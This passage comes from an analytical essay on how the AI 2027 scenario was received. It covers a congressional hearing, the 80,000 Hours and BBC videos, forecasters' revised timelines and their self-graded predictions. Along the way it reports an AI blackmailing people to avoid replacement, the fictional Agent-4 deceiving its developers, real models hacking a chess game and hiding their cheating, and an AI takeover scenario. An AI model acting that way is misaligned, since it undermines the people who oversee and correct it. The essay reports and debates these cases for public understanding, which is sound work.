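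In the commercial race, Beall favoured deregulation, faster military use of AI and tighter controls on chips. He cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips, worth $2 billion, into China the year before. For superintelligence, he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test for loss of control. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he thought America should consider a narrow dialogue with China, provided each side could verify what the other was doing.

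### Where the ideas came from

*Washington is waking up to AGI*, published that week in the newsletter Transformer, said the hearing showed a level of awareness "unthinkable just months ago". It cited recent essays by the Democrats Pete Buttigieg and Chris Murphy as further signs, but admitted that this might be wishful thinking and recalled a similar burst of interest in spring 2023. Neither the timing nor the themes show that AI 2027 was responsible, and most of the people who sounded as though they had read it had got their material elsewhere.

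| Raised at the hearing | Nearest counterpart in AI 2027 | Speaker's apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 (Clark) | Superhuman coder in early 2027 | Anthropic's own forecast |
| Blackmail by an AI facing replacement (Dunn) | Agent-4 working against OpenBrain | Anthropic's experiment |
| A rogue AI army (Krishnamoorthi) | The race ending | *The Matrix* |
| Superintelligence as an existential threat (Tokuda) | The race ending | Beall's testimony |
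| AI that does its own research (Moran) | Agent-4 designing Agent-5 | Not given |

The last row is the most likely example of a politician borrowing from AI 2027. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, said he understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and development and "effectively write" their own rules, sometimes in ways people couldn't control. Self-accelerating research separates AI 2027 from most other warnings, and an ordinary news reader in June 2025 might not have come across the idea. Clark's reply could almost have been a summary of the scenario's autumn of 2027. He said nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail people.

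Still, Moran could have learned about automated research in other ways. Companies such as Anthropic were openly discussing it, and Clark was sitting in front of him. AI 2027 may also have influenced people indirectly, through staff or witnesses who had read it, but that would be hard to detect because a congressman who gets an idea from an aide rarely knows where the aide got it. A detail peculiar to the story, such as an AI that thinks in "neuralese" or a committee that votes 6–4, would be much better evidence, but none came up.

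Vance had certainly read something by Kokotajlo, but little of what he said resembled it. Moran's remarks did resemble it, though he may never have read it.

### Caution or speed

Moran's exchange with Beall also shows how easily people on both sides could use the same idea. Moran asked what red line America could not allow China to cross. Beall said the danger starts once an AI can build its own successors, which would be true in California as well as Beijing. Moran "absolutely" agreed, compared the moment to when America became a superpower, and concluded that "we have to win this race".

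Other members reached the same conclusion more directly. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, wanted America to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He thought the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He did not ask whether that country could control the superintelligence it built. Clark questioned the comparison to the Manhattan Project, but only because private companies, rather than the government, had started the work on AI.

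Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then asked where to put data centres and whether too much safety would slow America down. Thomas Mahnken, the third witness, who runs a defence think tank, answered "Absolutely" to the second question and said he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risks. Clark disagreed that there was a trade-off and argued that safer AI would sell better, as cars with airbags do.

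Clark's comparison works for ordinary products because customers can see which cars are unsafe. It works less well for the danger in AI 2027, where Agent-5 is an excellent product and its users are delighted with it. Customers can't reject an AI over a fault that appears only after it has taken power.

Beall had a better way to reconcile caution with competition. He argued that America's speed relative to China mattered more than its absolute speed, so America could be careful if it also slowed China down. For example, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain when the committee votes in AI 2027. If DeepCent steals nothing more, OpenBrain can stop for about two months before DeepCent catches up. Chip controls that halved DeepCent's speed would extend that time to about four months. The President uses a similar logic in the slowdown ending when he gives OpenBrain its rivals' computing power.

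AI 2027 partly supports politicians who want to outrun China, because an American lead is useful in the scenario. But the lead helps only by giving America time to stop, and only if someone then decides to stop. Torres, Johnson and Moran wanted the lead, but none of them said what they would do with it. Mowshowitz saw this possibility in Vance's answer, and hoped that America might become strong enough to pause without waiting for China. Vance has given no sign that he wants a lead for that purpose.

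Seth Moulton, a Democrat from Massachusetts, did ask what should come after winning. He wanted an international agreement, like the Geneva Conventions, that would at least limit the most extreme uses of AI. When he asked Mahnken which rules should be non-negotiable, Mahnken replied that the world was too far from such an agreement to say. Short of time, Moulton asked about first steps instead, and Mahnken suggested that America lead its allies.

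### Laws, briefings and a British speech

None of the bills that members discussed can be traced to AI 2027. The Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through cloud services, dates from the previous Congress, before AI 2027 was published. On the day of the hearing, Krishnamoorthi and the chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to keep Chinese and Russian AI models out of the federal government. That bill grew out of the committee's investigation of DeepSeek. Moolenaar's Chip Security Act, meant to stop smuggling, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are. Kokotajlo also wants chips tracked, but as part of an agreement with China.

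Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act is the closest in spirit to AI 2027. It also faces the same difficulty that OpenBrain has with Agent-4, because a law that requires alignment needs someone who can test for it. When Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, asked whether independent checks should be mandatory for some high-risk systems, Clark said it was too early because experts hadn't yet agreed on the tests. He hoped to have them within a year, in time for the powerful AI he expected at the end of 2026.

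Congress was meanwhile considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer wrote that this did "not reflect situational awareness". Members alarmed by Claude's blackmail could vote the same week on a budget bill containing the moratorium, which might stop states from doing anything about it.

Advocates also approach politicians directly. ControlAI briefs British lawmakers and asks them to support a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders has met researchers who warn of AI catastrophe. Such meetings make it easier to tell who delivered the warning, but harder to attribute a politician's response to AI 2027. A lawmaker who backs a ban after a briefing has probably responded to the people who asked for one, and AI 2027 does not call for a ban.

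Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further than anyone in the American administration. In a speech on 30 November 2026, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

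By then Burnham could have heard about self-improving AI from many people, including the heads of the companies building it. In September a parliamentary committee had also called for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

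## The 80,000 Hours video about AI 2027

AI 2027 reached its largest known audience through a YouTube film, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), which retells the scenario in a little over half an hour and had more than 10 million views by March 2026. 80,000 Hours, the career-advice group, released the film on 9 July 2025, with the former actor Aric Floyd presenting, as the first long film on its new channel, AI in Context. Chana Messinger, who runs the group's video programme, later published the film's budget, audience figures and viewers' complaints, so outsiders can check in unusual detail how an advocacy organisation presented the scenario.

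### The retelling

Floyd begins with AI 2027's first claim, that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution did. Before telling the story, he gives viewers reasons to trust the people who wrote it. In the transcript that 80,000 Hours published with its podcast, he calls AI 2027 "a thoroughly researched report from a thoroughly impressive group of researchers". He lists four of Kokotajlo's correct predictions from 2021 and says that Kokotajlo is known for being "very early and very right". He doesn't mention the predictions that failed, such as the wave of AI propaganda.

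He then says that "the world sat up and listened", from politicians in Washington to the world's most cited computer scientist. The scientist is Yoshua Bengio, though Floyd doesn't name him aloud. The only politician is Vance, who says in a clip from his interview with Douthat that he is worried and has read the paper. In the same interview Vance predicted a slow pace of change, so the clip makes him sound more persuaded than he was. *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter, was more careful, saying only that Vance "claims to have read the report".

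Lifland later said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the team had written a story because a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Floyd adds to this effect by narrating in the present tense and using blocks to show how much computing power each model needs, until he runs out of blocks at Agent-0. When AI begins to speed up AI research in the story, he stops to explain feedback loops, using the example of March 2020, when Covid infections doubled about every three days. At that rate, 500 cases become about a million in 33 days.

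Floyd also explains misalignment more clearly than most of the podcast hosts did. He compares Agent-2 to Leslie Knope, an official in the sitcom *Parks and Recreation* who sincerely wants what her department wants but is sometimes too nice. He likens Agent-3 to a company that is told to maximise profit and starts cutting corners. Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from people's and deliberately misleads them. Floyd says this seemingly far-fetched part of the story is "one of the most grounded". He mentions real AI systems that hacked a computer to win at chess, and others that learned to hide their cheating after people objected to it.

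After the whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, Floyd asks viewers to pause the film and decide how they would vote on the committee, then tells both endings. The video covers the theft of Agent-2, the leak and the vote, none of which came up in Douthat's or Beck's interview.

The video's largest change is to how people die. Floyd leaves out the biological attack in AI 2027's race ending and says "There's no sudden apocalypse". In his version, the AI reshapes the world for its own purposes until humanity "eventually" goes extinct, for the same reason that people killed chimpanzees to build Kinshasa. He gives no date. This version is less lurid and conveys the AI's indifference well. But it contradicts AI 2027 and avoids the question, which several sceptics have raised, of whether an AI could carry out such an attack.

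### Doubts and requests

Floyd discusses doubts about the scenario only after both endings, about three-quarters of the way through the video. He thinks it very unlikely that events will follow the scenario exactly, but says that anyone who treats it as pure fiction is missing the point. He then plays clips of experts, again without naming them aloud. One calls the slowdown ending's easy solution to misalignment "a fantasy story". Another says the public would not accept either ending unless democracy had collapsed. A third has heard for 12 or 15 years that AGI is just around the corner, and expects it to take at least another decade and probably much longer. In the remaining clips, experts suggest a somewhat slower takeoff or a date closer to 2031. The clips total about 225 words, or perhaps a minute and a half of speech.

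Floyd tells viewers that the experts all expect "a wild future" and disagree only about whether it will arrive before children now in kindergarten have finished college. This is a poor summary, because the first two objections are about whether slowing down a little would be enough to make superintelligence safe and whether voters would put up with any of it, not about timing. Floyd then reads out a statement by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that dismissing superintelligence as science fiction is "a sign of total unseriousness". So viewers hear objections, but Floyd immediately tells them that the objections change little.

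The film ends with three lessons: AGI could arrive soon, the world will not be ready for it by default, and it will affect jobs, politics and power. In an interview clip, someone argues that companies shouldn't be allowed to build superintelligence until they can make it safe and democratically accountable. Floyd asks for much less. He wants viewers to learn more, look out for ways to help, and follow the links to courses, jobs and volunteering. He also asks them to like the film, subscribe, comment, and share it with a sceptical friend, a curious uncle or "maybe your local member of Congress". He never says aloud that 80,000 Hours made the film, or that the group advises people to work on AI.

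### Cost and audience

Messinger (2025) recalled in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that the team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 the video had 8.9 million. It had also brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers, and 97.3% of its ratings were likes.

The film took about nine weeks to make. Direct costs were about $50,000, and staff put in about 450 hours. Messinger estimated the total cost at about $160,000, which implies she valued staff time at roughly $244 an hour. People had spent about 1.4 million hours watching the film, so each hour of viewing cost about 11 cents, or less than 4 cents excluding staff time.

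However, Messinger thought an hour of viewing was worth only between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely to be people the group wants to reach and are probably less attentive, although most would never have found the group otherwise. On her estimates, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between about $0.34 and $34, a range that mostly reflects how little anyone knew about what the viewing achieved. She considered even the higher figure good value compared with the group's other programmes.

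On average, people watched 29% of the film, or a little over nine minutes. A viewer who left at that point would have reached about January 2027 in the story, when OpenBrain is training Agent-2. They would have heard about Kokotajlo's successful predictions, but nothing from the critics. Some viewers leave within seconds and others stay to the end, so the average doesn't show how many heard the critics' doubts, and Messinger did not publish that number.

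### Why so many people watched

Messinger thought the subject was probably a major reason for the film's success. A BBC video about AI 2027 was also unusually popular, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did 8.1 times as well as her average. Messinger also credited the story, the strong opening, the emotional ending, the serious researchers the film cites, and Floyd, who understood the subject and had his own opinions about it. The cinematic look was partly an accident, because the team had been aiming for something more like a news explainer. It came largely from Phoebe Brooks, the director and editor, who had worked in film.

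Promotion also helped. 80,000 Hours advertised the film to its 500,000 newsletter subscribers, and the team kept testing titles and thumbnails on YouTube, which Messinger called "crucial". The share of people who clicked on the film rose over time, so the strangers YouTube showed it to seem to have been more interested than the newsletter's readers.

The team made a second film to find out which of these explanations was right. It covered the day in July 2025 when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting Nazi abuse and calling itself "MechaHitler". The team wrote in *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi and what it means*, the post that launched the film, that they suspected the first one had been "lightning in a bottle". They wanted to test whether high production values, a good story and a length of 35 to 40 minutes would work again with a story they had written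 themselves.

| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | About $50,000 | About $64,000 |
| Total with staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Views from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.42 |

Messinger gives $0.39 for the last figure, but her own totals come to $0.42. She also assumed the second film took as many staff hours as the first, without asking the staff again.

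The MechaHitler film did far better than the team had expected of the first one, so AI 2027 wasn't the only subject that could draw a large audience. But it had less than a third as many views as the AI 2027 film, despite having the same presenter and director, and on most days after its release the older film drew more. The AI 2027 film had been out for three months longer, which explains some of the gap. Messinger suggested that people were also more inclined to send the first film to their friends, that the second lacked an emotional climax, and that a new channel's second film is less exciting than its first. The second film also had advantages. The channel had nearly 200,000 subscribers by then, and Hank Green, a very popular YouTuber, recommended the film enthusiastically, though his recommendation had no visible effect on its views. The two films differ in too many ways for a comparison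 to show which factor mattered most.

### Did anyone act on it?

80,000 Hours wants people to change what they do with their careers, and views of the video are only a means to that. Messinger wrote that her team didn't "have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". She wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned, but the team wasn't sure what.

Stien, a reader who works at the animal charity evaluator ACE, asked what the team was evaluating the films for. Stien wrote that reaching many people "does not equal changing the path we're on". Animal charities have made many documentaries, often because someone's experience or intuition suggested they would work, and there is still no clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals. Messinger replied in January 2026 that Stien was basically right, and that "we don't know how much impact we're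 having". She called this the biggest open question for her team and hoped for a clearer answer within one or two quarters.

She did have some anecdotes. Bengio had given good feedback, two people at an AI safety research centre said it was the one thing they would recommend to a friend, and someone who interviewed important people reported that AI 2027 was the one thing that had "cut through". These show that the film impressed people who already cared about AI, or who knew someone who did, but they are little evidence of how the millions of other viewers responded.

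### Missing caveats

One of the most detailed criticisms came from a commenter on Messinger's retrospective, who thought the film should have prominently warned viewers that AI 2027 depends on its authors' guesses, that its timelines model gives much the same answer whatever data goes in, and that the METR measurements it extrapolates have serious problems. The commenter doubted that viewers would know any of this by the end.

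The transcript supports the complaint. Floyd mentions neither the model nor METR, and describes AI 2027 as thoroughly researched without saying how much of that research is judgement calls. The closest the video comes to a warning is when an interviewee asks how the trends in computing power, revenue and test scores will fit together, and answers "we don't know".

The film could have said in one sentence that the authors disagreed about the dates. It would be unfair to expect a film for the general public to explain the arithmetic of shrinking doubling times, and titotal's critique came out only in June 2025, after the main filming.

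The commenter also accused the film of implying that most AI experts agree with AI 2027. Floyd doesn't say this, but he chooses which experts to present and then says what they have in common. The commenter cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI, and a 2023 survey in which the median date for AGI was decades later than in the scenario. The 2025 survey is especially hard to reconcile with the film's first lesson, that there is "no grand discovery, no fundamental challenge that needs to be solved".

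Kokotajlo made a weaker claim. Shortly after the film's audio ended on the podcast, he told Rodriguez that companies would first automate AI research and then "achieve all of those wonderful paradigm shifts" needed for true superintelligence. Someone who watched only the film could easily conclude that bigger computers would be enough to reach it.

The makers have only partly answered the criticism. 80,000 Hours promised in its newsletter that the film would highlight "some criticisms and counterarguments", and it does. Messinger's list of YouTube commenters' complaints includes "too speculative", the US–China framing and the belief in what AI can do, but she did not reply to these complaints in the retrospective. Floyd does defend the US–China framing in the transcript, saying that the story isn't about "any one country being evil".

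### A story in place of an argument

Reardon, a former employee of 80,000 Hours who hosts a podcast with Messinger, criticised the film mainly for not making an argument. This is about half right, since Floyd does argue that AI could become misaligned. He points out that companies train their models instead of specifying their goals exactly, that the training rewards a model for looking good, and that some models have already cheated and hidden it. He also argues that competition makes it hard for any company to stop.

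He doesn't argue that AI could get from superhuman coding to superhuman research in a few months, as it does in the film. The film doesn't mention Newman's bottlenecks, the shortage of chips for experiments or the time it takes to build factories. He offers little more than the comparison with chimpanzees to support the step from a powerful AI to human extinction. Viewers who doubted either step at the start would have little reason to change their minds.

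The makers chose a story deliberately. When they launched the channel, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd wrote that a compelling story would give a wide audience a reason to watch, even if viewers didn't yet know or trust them. They suspected that a video explaining why AI might be an existential risk would depend more on trust that viewers already had. The choice makes sense as a way to attract viewers, but it is less convincing as a way to persuade them, because they have to take the details of a forecast largely on trust, whereas they can check the steps of an argument.

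They later partly accepted Reardon's criticism. Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* that their first two films had been "circling around the central message", and that they wanted to go through a whole argument for worrying about loss of control at least once. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* also said that the films had circled the big idea "without hitting it head-on". They tried to fix this in the channel's third film, about the MIRI book of that name.

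### Alarm without a plan

YouTube commenters accused the film of fear-mongering, and some viewers who liked it said it left them feeling there was nothing they could do. One person who had already read AI 2027 wrote that the film made them more emotional than the text had.

Floyd does suggest things to do, so the charge isn't literally true. But the requests that anyone could carry out right away are mostly about the film itself, such as commenting on it and sharing it. The rest are vague or apply mainly to people who might change careers. He jokes that people who are neither enthusiastic nor dismissive could "stress out about it a lot" and perhaps act, but he doesn't name a law to support or an organisation to join.

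The job links caused a separate argument. Soon after the release, three of the top five vacancies on the group's job board were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies Floyd names as the serious players in the race to build AGI. 80,000 Hours answered that its policy was not to list jobs making AI more capable at those companies, and that it looked for jobs that could really improve safety. Its critics thought that safety work inside such companies often helps them sell their products. That dispute is much older than the film, but the film directed a new and less experienced audience to the disputed jobs.

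Messinger and Floyd accepted the general point. In March 2026 they said they could have done better on next steps. They built a new web page for people who wanted more background, more skills or a list of opportunities.

### The BBC's version

BBC World Service published its own video about the scenario, *AI2027* (2025), on 1 August, three weeks after 80,000 Hours released its film. The eight-minute video illustrates the story with scenes that the BBC generated with AI. Unlike 80,000 Hours, the BBC doesn't give careers advice, and it had no reason to want viewers to believe the scenario, but its video isn't consistently more cautious than the 80,000 Hours film.

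The video opens with "This is what the world will look like", over pictures of a high-tech utopia, and only then attributes the claim to a group of researchers. After that, the narrator is careful to remind viewers, more than a dozen times, that "the scenario says" or "the researchers imagine" what comes next. By contrast, once Floyd is into the story, he mostly tells it as though it were happening.

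| | 80,000 Hours | BBC World Service |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of Agent-2 | Included | Left out |
| Committee vote | Included, with both results | Left out |
| How humanity dies | Gradually, with no date | Biological weapons in the "mid-2030s" |
| Critics | Several, unnamed in the narration | Gary Marcus |
| Slowdown ending | Told as a story | Thomas Larsen summarises it |
| Last word | Share the film and get involved | The race "is on" |

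The BBC gave about 74 seconds to criticism, including Marcus's, which is nearly as much as the 80,000 Hours video gives its critics in four times the length. Marcus was also kinder to AI 2027 than he had been elsewhere, when he called it a work of fiction. Here he praised it as vivid and thought-provoking, and said that it was "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon". He liked it as a motivation to think about regulation and treaties, but doubted the specific story. That distinction is more useful to a viewer than Floyd's suggestion that the experts disagree only about dates.

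The narrator's own criticism is weaker. The video reports critics' complaint that AI 2027 "fails to detail" how the AIs make such huge leaps in intelligence, but the scenario and its supplements give a great deal of detail, including estimated speed-ups for each stage. The better criticism is that many of these estimates are guesses. The comparison with driverless cars, which people ten years ago expected to see everywhere, is fairer.

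Unlike 80,000 Hours, BBC World Service then compared the scenario with the industry's promises. Sam Altman had recently predicted that superintelligence would arrive gently and bring abundance, which the narrator said was arguably "just as sci-fi as AI 2027". The comparison is a good one because it encourages viewers to be as sceptical of the people selling the technology as they are of the scenario.

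The BBC also got the date wrong. AI 2027 puts the biological attack in mid-2030, but the BBC's video puts it in the mid-2030s, and its chapter list says that humanity dies out in 2035. The video's YouTube description says that AI will go rogue in 2027 and cause extinction "within a decade". The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, seems to have added the ten years to 2027. Its article *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* told readers that AI 2027 predicted the end of humanity by 2037, and invited them to watch the BBC's footage of "exactly how it will happen".

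## Revised dates, graded predictions and the sequel AI 2040

Much of the confusion about AI 2027's dates began with its title. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI (the mode), but their median estimates were later. In January 2026 several newspapers mixed up the mode and the median, which made a change of a few years in the forecast look much larger.

### The most likely year and the median year

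An invented forecast, made in 2025, shows how the two can differ.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 10% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The modal year is 2027, because no other single year has a higher chance. But this forecaster thinks AGI will probably not arrive by the end of 2027. The median year is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. The median is later than the mode because AGI can't arrive earlier than today but could take decades. If the forecaster told one reporter "2027" and another "2029", the second might write that AGI had slipped by two years, although the forecast hadn't changed.

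The real forecasts for the automation of coding in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) are even more lopsided. Lifland gave it a 10% chance by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance only by October 2070.

The most likely of many possible outcomes can still be unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular kind of misaligned goal that the AIs have in the story. He said an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict that "anything you say individually will be unlikely".

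The title AI 2027 matched Kokotajlo's own forecast better when the project began than when it was published. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces his median back to 2018, when it was about 2070. It had fallen to 2027 by December 2022 and was still 2027 when the team started its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median stayed well after 2027, at 2038 when the team started the draft and 2031 when it published.

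Kokotajlo and colleagues added a clarification to the top of the scenario on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after it came out. They wrote that "2027 was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication" and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Lifland's median was four years later than 2027. Millions of people had watched videos about the scenario before the clarification appeared, and few of them are likely to have gone back to read it.

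### Doom postponed

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model with later dates, and this time the press noticed quickly. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Irish Examiner* ran the same story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* accused Kokotajlo and his collaborators of "backpedaling". The business magazine *Inc* wrote that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". Kokotajlo had never predicted that, and even in the race ending of AI 2027, most people survive until 2030.

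The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* presented the quote in its headline as an expert's warning "in 'doom timeline'". But the expert, Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez, told the newspaper that he did not agree with the timeline. He had said only that AI could be humanity's last technology if nobody works out how to make it safe.

The article gave 2034 as the group's revised prediction for superintelligence. It also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that his timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still", at around 2030. It did not explain the four-year difference between the two dates. The newspaper presented his remark as a comment on the new model, but he had made it in November, before the model came out.

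The AI Futures Project explained that 2034 was the date its website displayed by default, using Lifland's settings, though several newspapers had attributed it to Kokotajlo. They had also compared the authors' old modal year, 2027, with the new model's central estimate, 2034, which suggested a delay of seven years. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

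The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved, and by more than "a bit". Kokotajlo's median was a little over three years away when AI 2027 came out, and almost five years away in January 2026. The group accepted some of the blame, admitting that it had not displayed its old medians or its new modal year very prominently, and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

In the LessWrong comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, a reader asked whether the authors had contacted the press. They had written to each publication's general address, and one publication replied, denying that anything was wrong with its article. The reader advised them to try the reporters and editors directly.

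| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

### Back towards 2027

Three months after this delay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their dates forward by about a year and a half. They now focused on a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

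New measurements from METR were a large part of the reason. Kokotajlo had thought that the length of task AI could manage was doubling every 5.5 months, and now thought it was doubling every four. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, also impressed him enough that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from handling tasks that take a person three years to handling tasks that take one year. At a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months, because going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings.

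In August the group again moved its dates slightly earlier and added a simpler method. Lifland and colleagues estimated how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, then extrapolated. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times. He assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

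The forecast date depends heavily on the current speed-up, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4 times in an internal survey, and starting from that figure gives September 2027. METR had measured a speed-up as low as 1.04 times, which it thought was biased downwards, and starting from that gives spring 2030. Kokotajlo combined this method with two others and settled on a median of November 2027.

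METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. According to Xinzhiyuan, METR estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions. METR guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

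All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

They also calculated that, if METR's guess about the 80% was right, the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of their scenario. The calculation covers only that measure, so other events in the scenario may not be five months early.

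In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the group had moved in the right direction, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He was also puzzled that people had needed a METR report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) made a more fundamental objection. METR's report concerns how fast AI is automating AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence much later accept that this could happen, but think other fields will slow AI down because data about them is hard to collect. The report contains no evidence on that question. Tadepalli also thought that Anthropic's researchers probably had more chips for experiments, which would explain some of the acceleration without AI's help. Critics had pointed to chips for experiments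 as a bottleneck in 2025, and the objection is a good one. If AI accounted for half of the extra speed instead of four-fifths, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.45 times.

The move to earlier dates seems to have had less coverage than the delay. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* ran the January story about the delay. Xinzhiyuan and several bloggers are known to have covered the group's new forecast in November. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told readers of Defense One, a military news site, that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the next year, but by then several sources were giving that warning. The comparison of coverage is tentative because other newspapers may have reported the revision.

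*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) was still repeating the January story in October 2026, after the group had twice moved its dates earlier. It reported that Kokotajlo had changed his median from 2027 to 2034, but neither year had been his median that January or when AI 2027 came out.

### Marking their own work

*AI 2027* promised that its concrete predictions would let people judge later who was right. In February, two of its authors graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). For each prediction with a number, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, with 1 meaning on pace and 0.5 meaning half as fast. They averaged these scores by category and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%, and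 in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

AI 2027's clearest miss was on the coding test. It predicted that the best score would rise 13 percentage points from 72%, but the score rose only 2.5 points. Revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. Computing power was mostly on pace, although the forecasters doubted that any company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

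A 65% pace still leads to alarming dates. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and their model put the period at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

They judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. AI 2027 predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but struggle to find users. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip, and the product did struggle to find users.

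Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast, so they had many chances to be lenient. AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. They didn't think this had become especially common, but counted the prediction as right in spirit because people were giving agents more independence. The length of task that AI could manage was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace by one curve and 0.66 times by another. They had published the second curve in error, and argued that the first represented their forecast better. They disclosed both figures, and also that averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the total to 75%. They used the lower figure in the headline result, which counts in their favour.

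The outside assessments are informal, but at least one was more generous. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post, found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and put the story roughly one month behind. That delay is significant because the scenario had been out for only five months at the end of August. If five months of the story took six months to happen, the pace was about 83%. In mid-2026 the company Apolo directed readers of its blog to a public tracker, where enthusiasts mark the predictions with green and red lights.

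None of these grades settles AI 2027's main dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, over what happens once AI can do AI research. A forecast could be right about revenue and chatbots in 2025 and completely wrong about the later effects of automated research.

### A plan instead of a prediction

AI Futures Project published the sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. Its six authors include Kokotajlo, Larsen and Greenblatt, the researcher who had defended AI 2027's arithmetic against Newman. They wrote that Plan A is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", the opposite of how they had described the first scenario.

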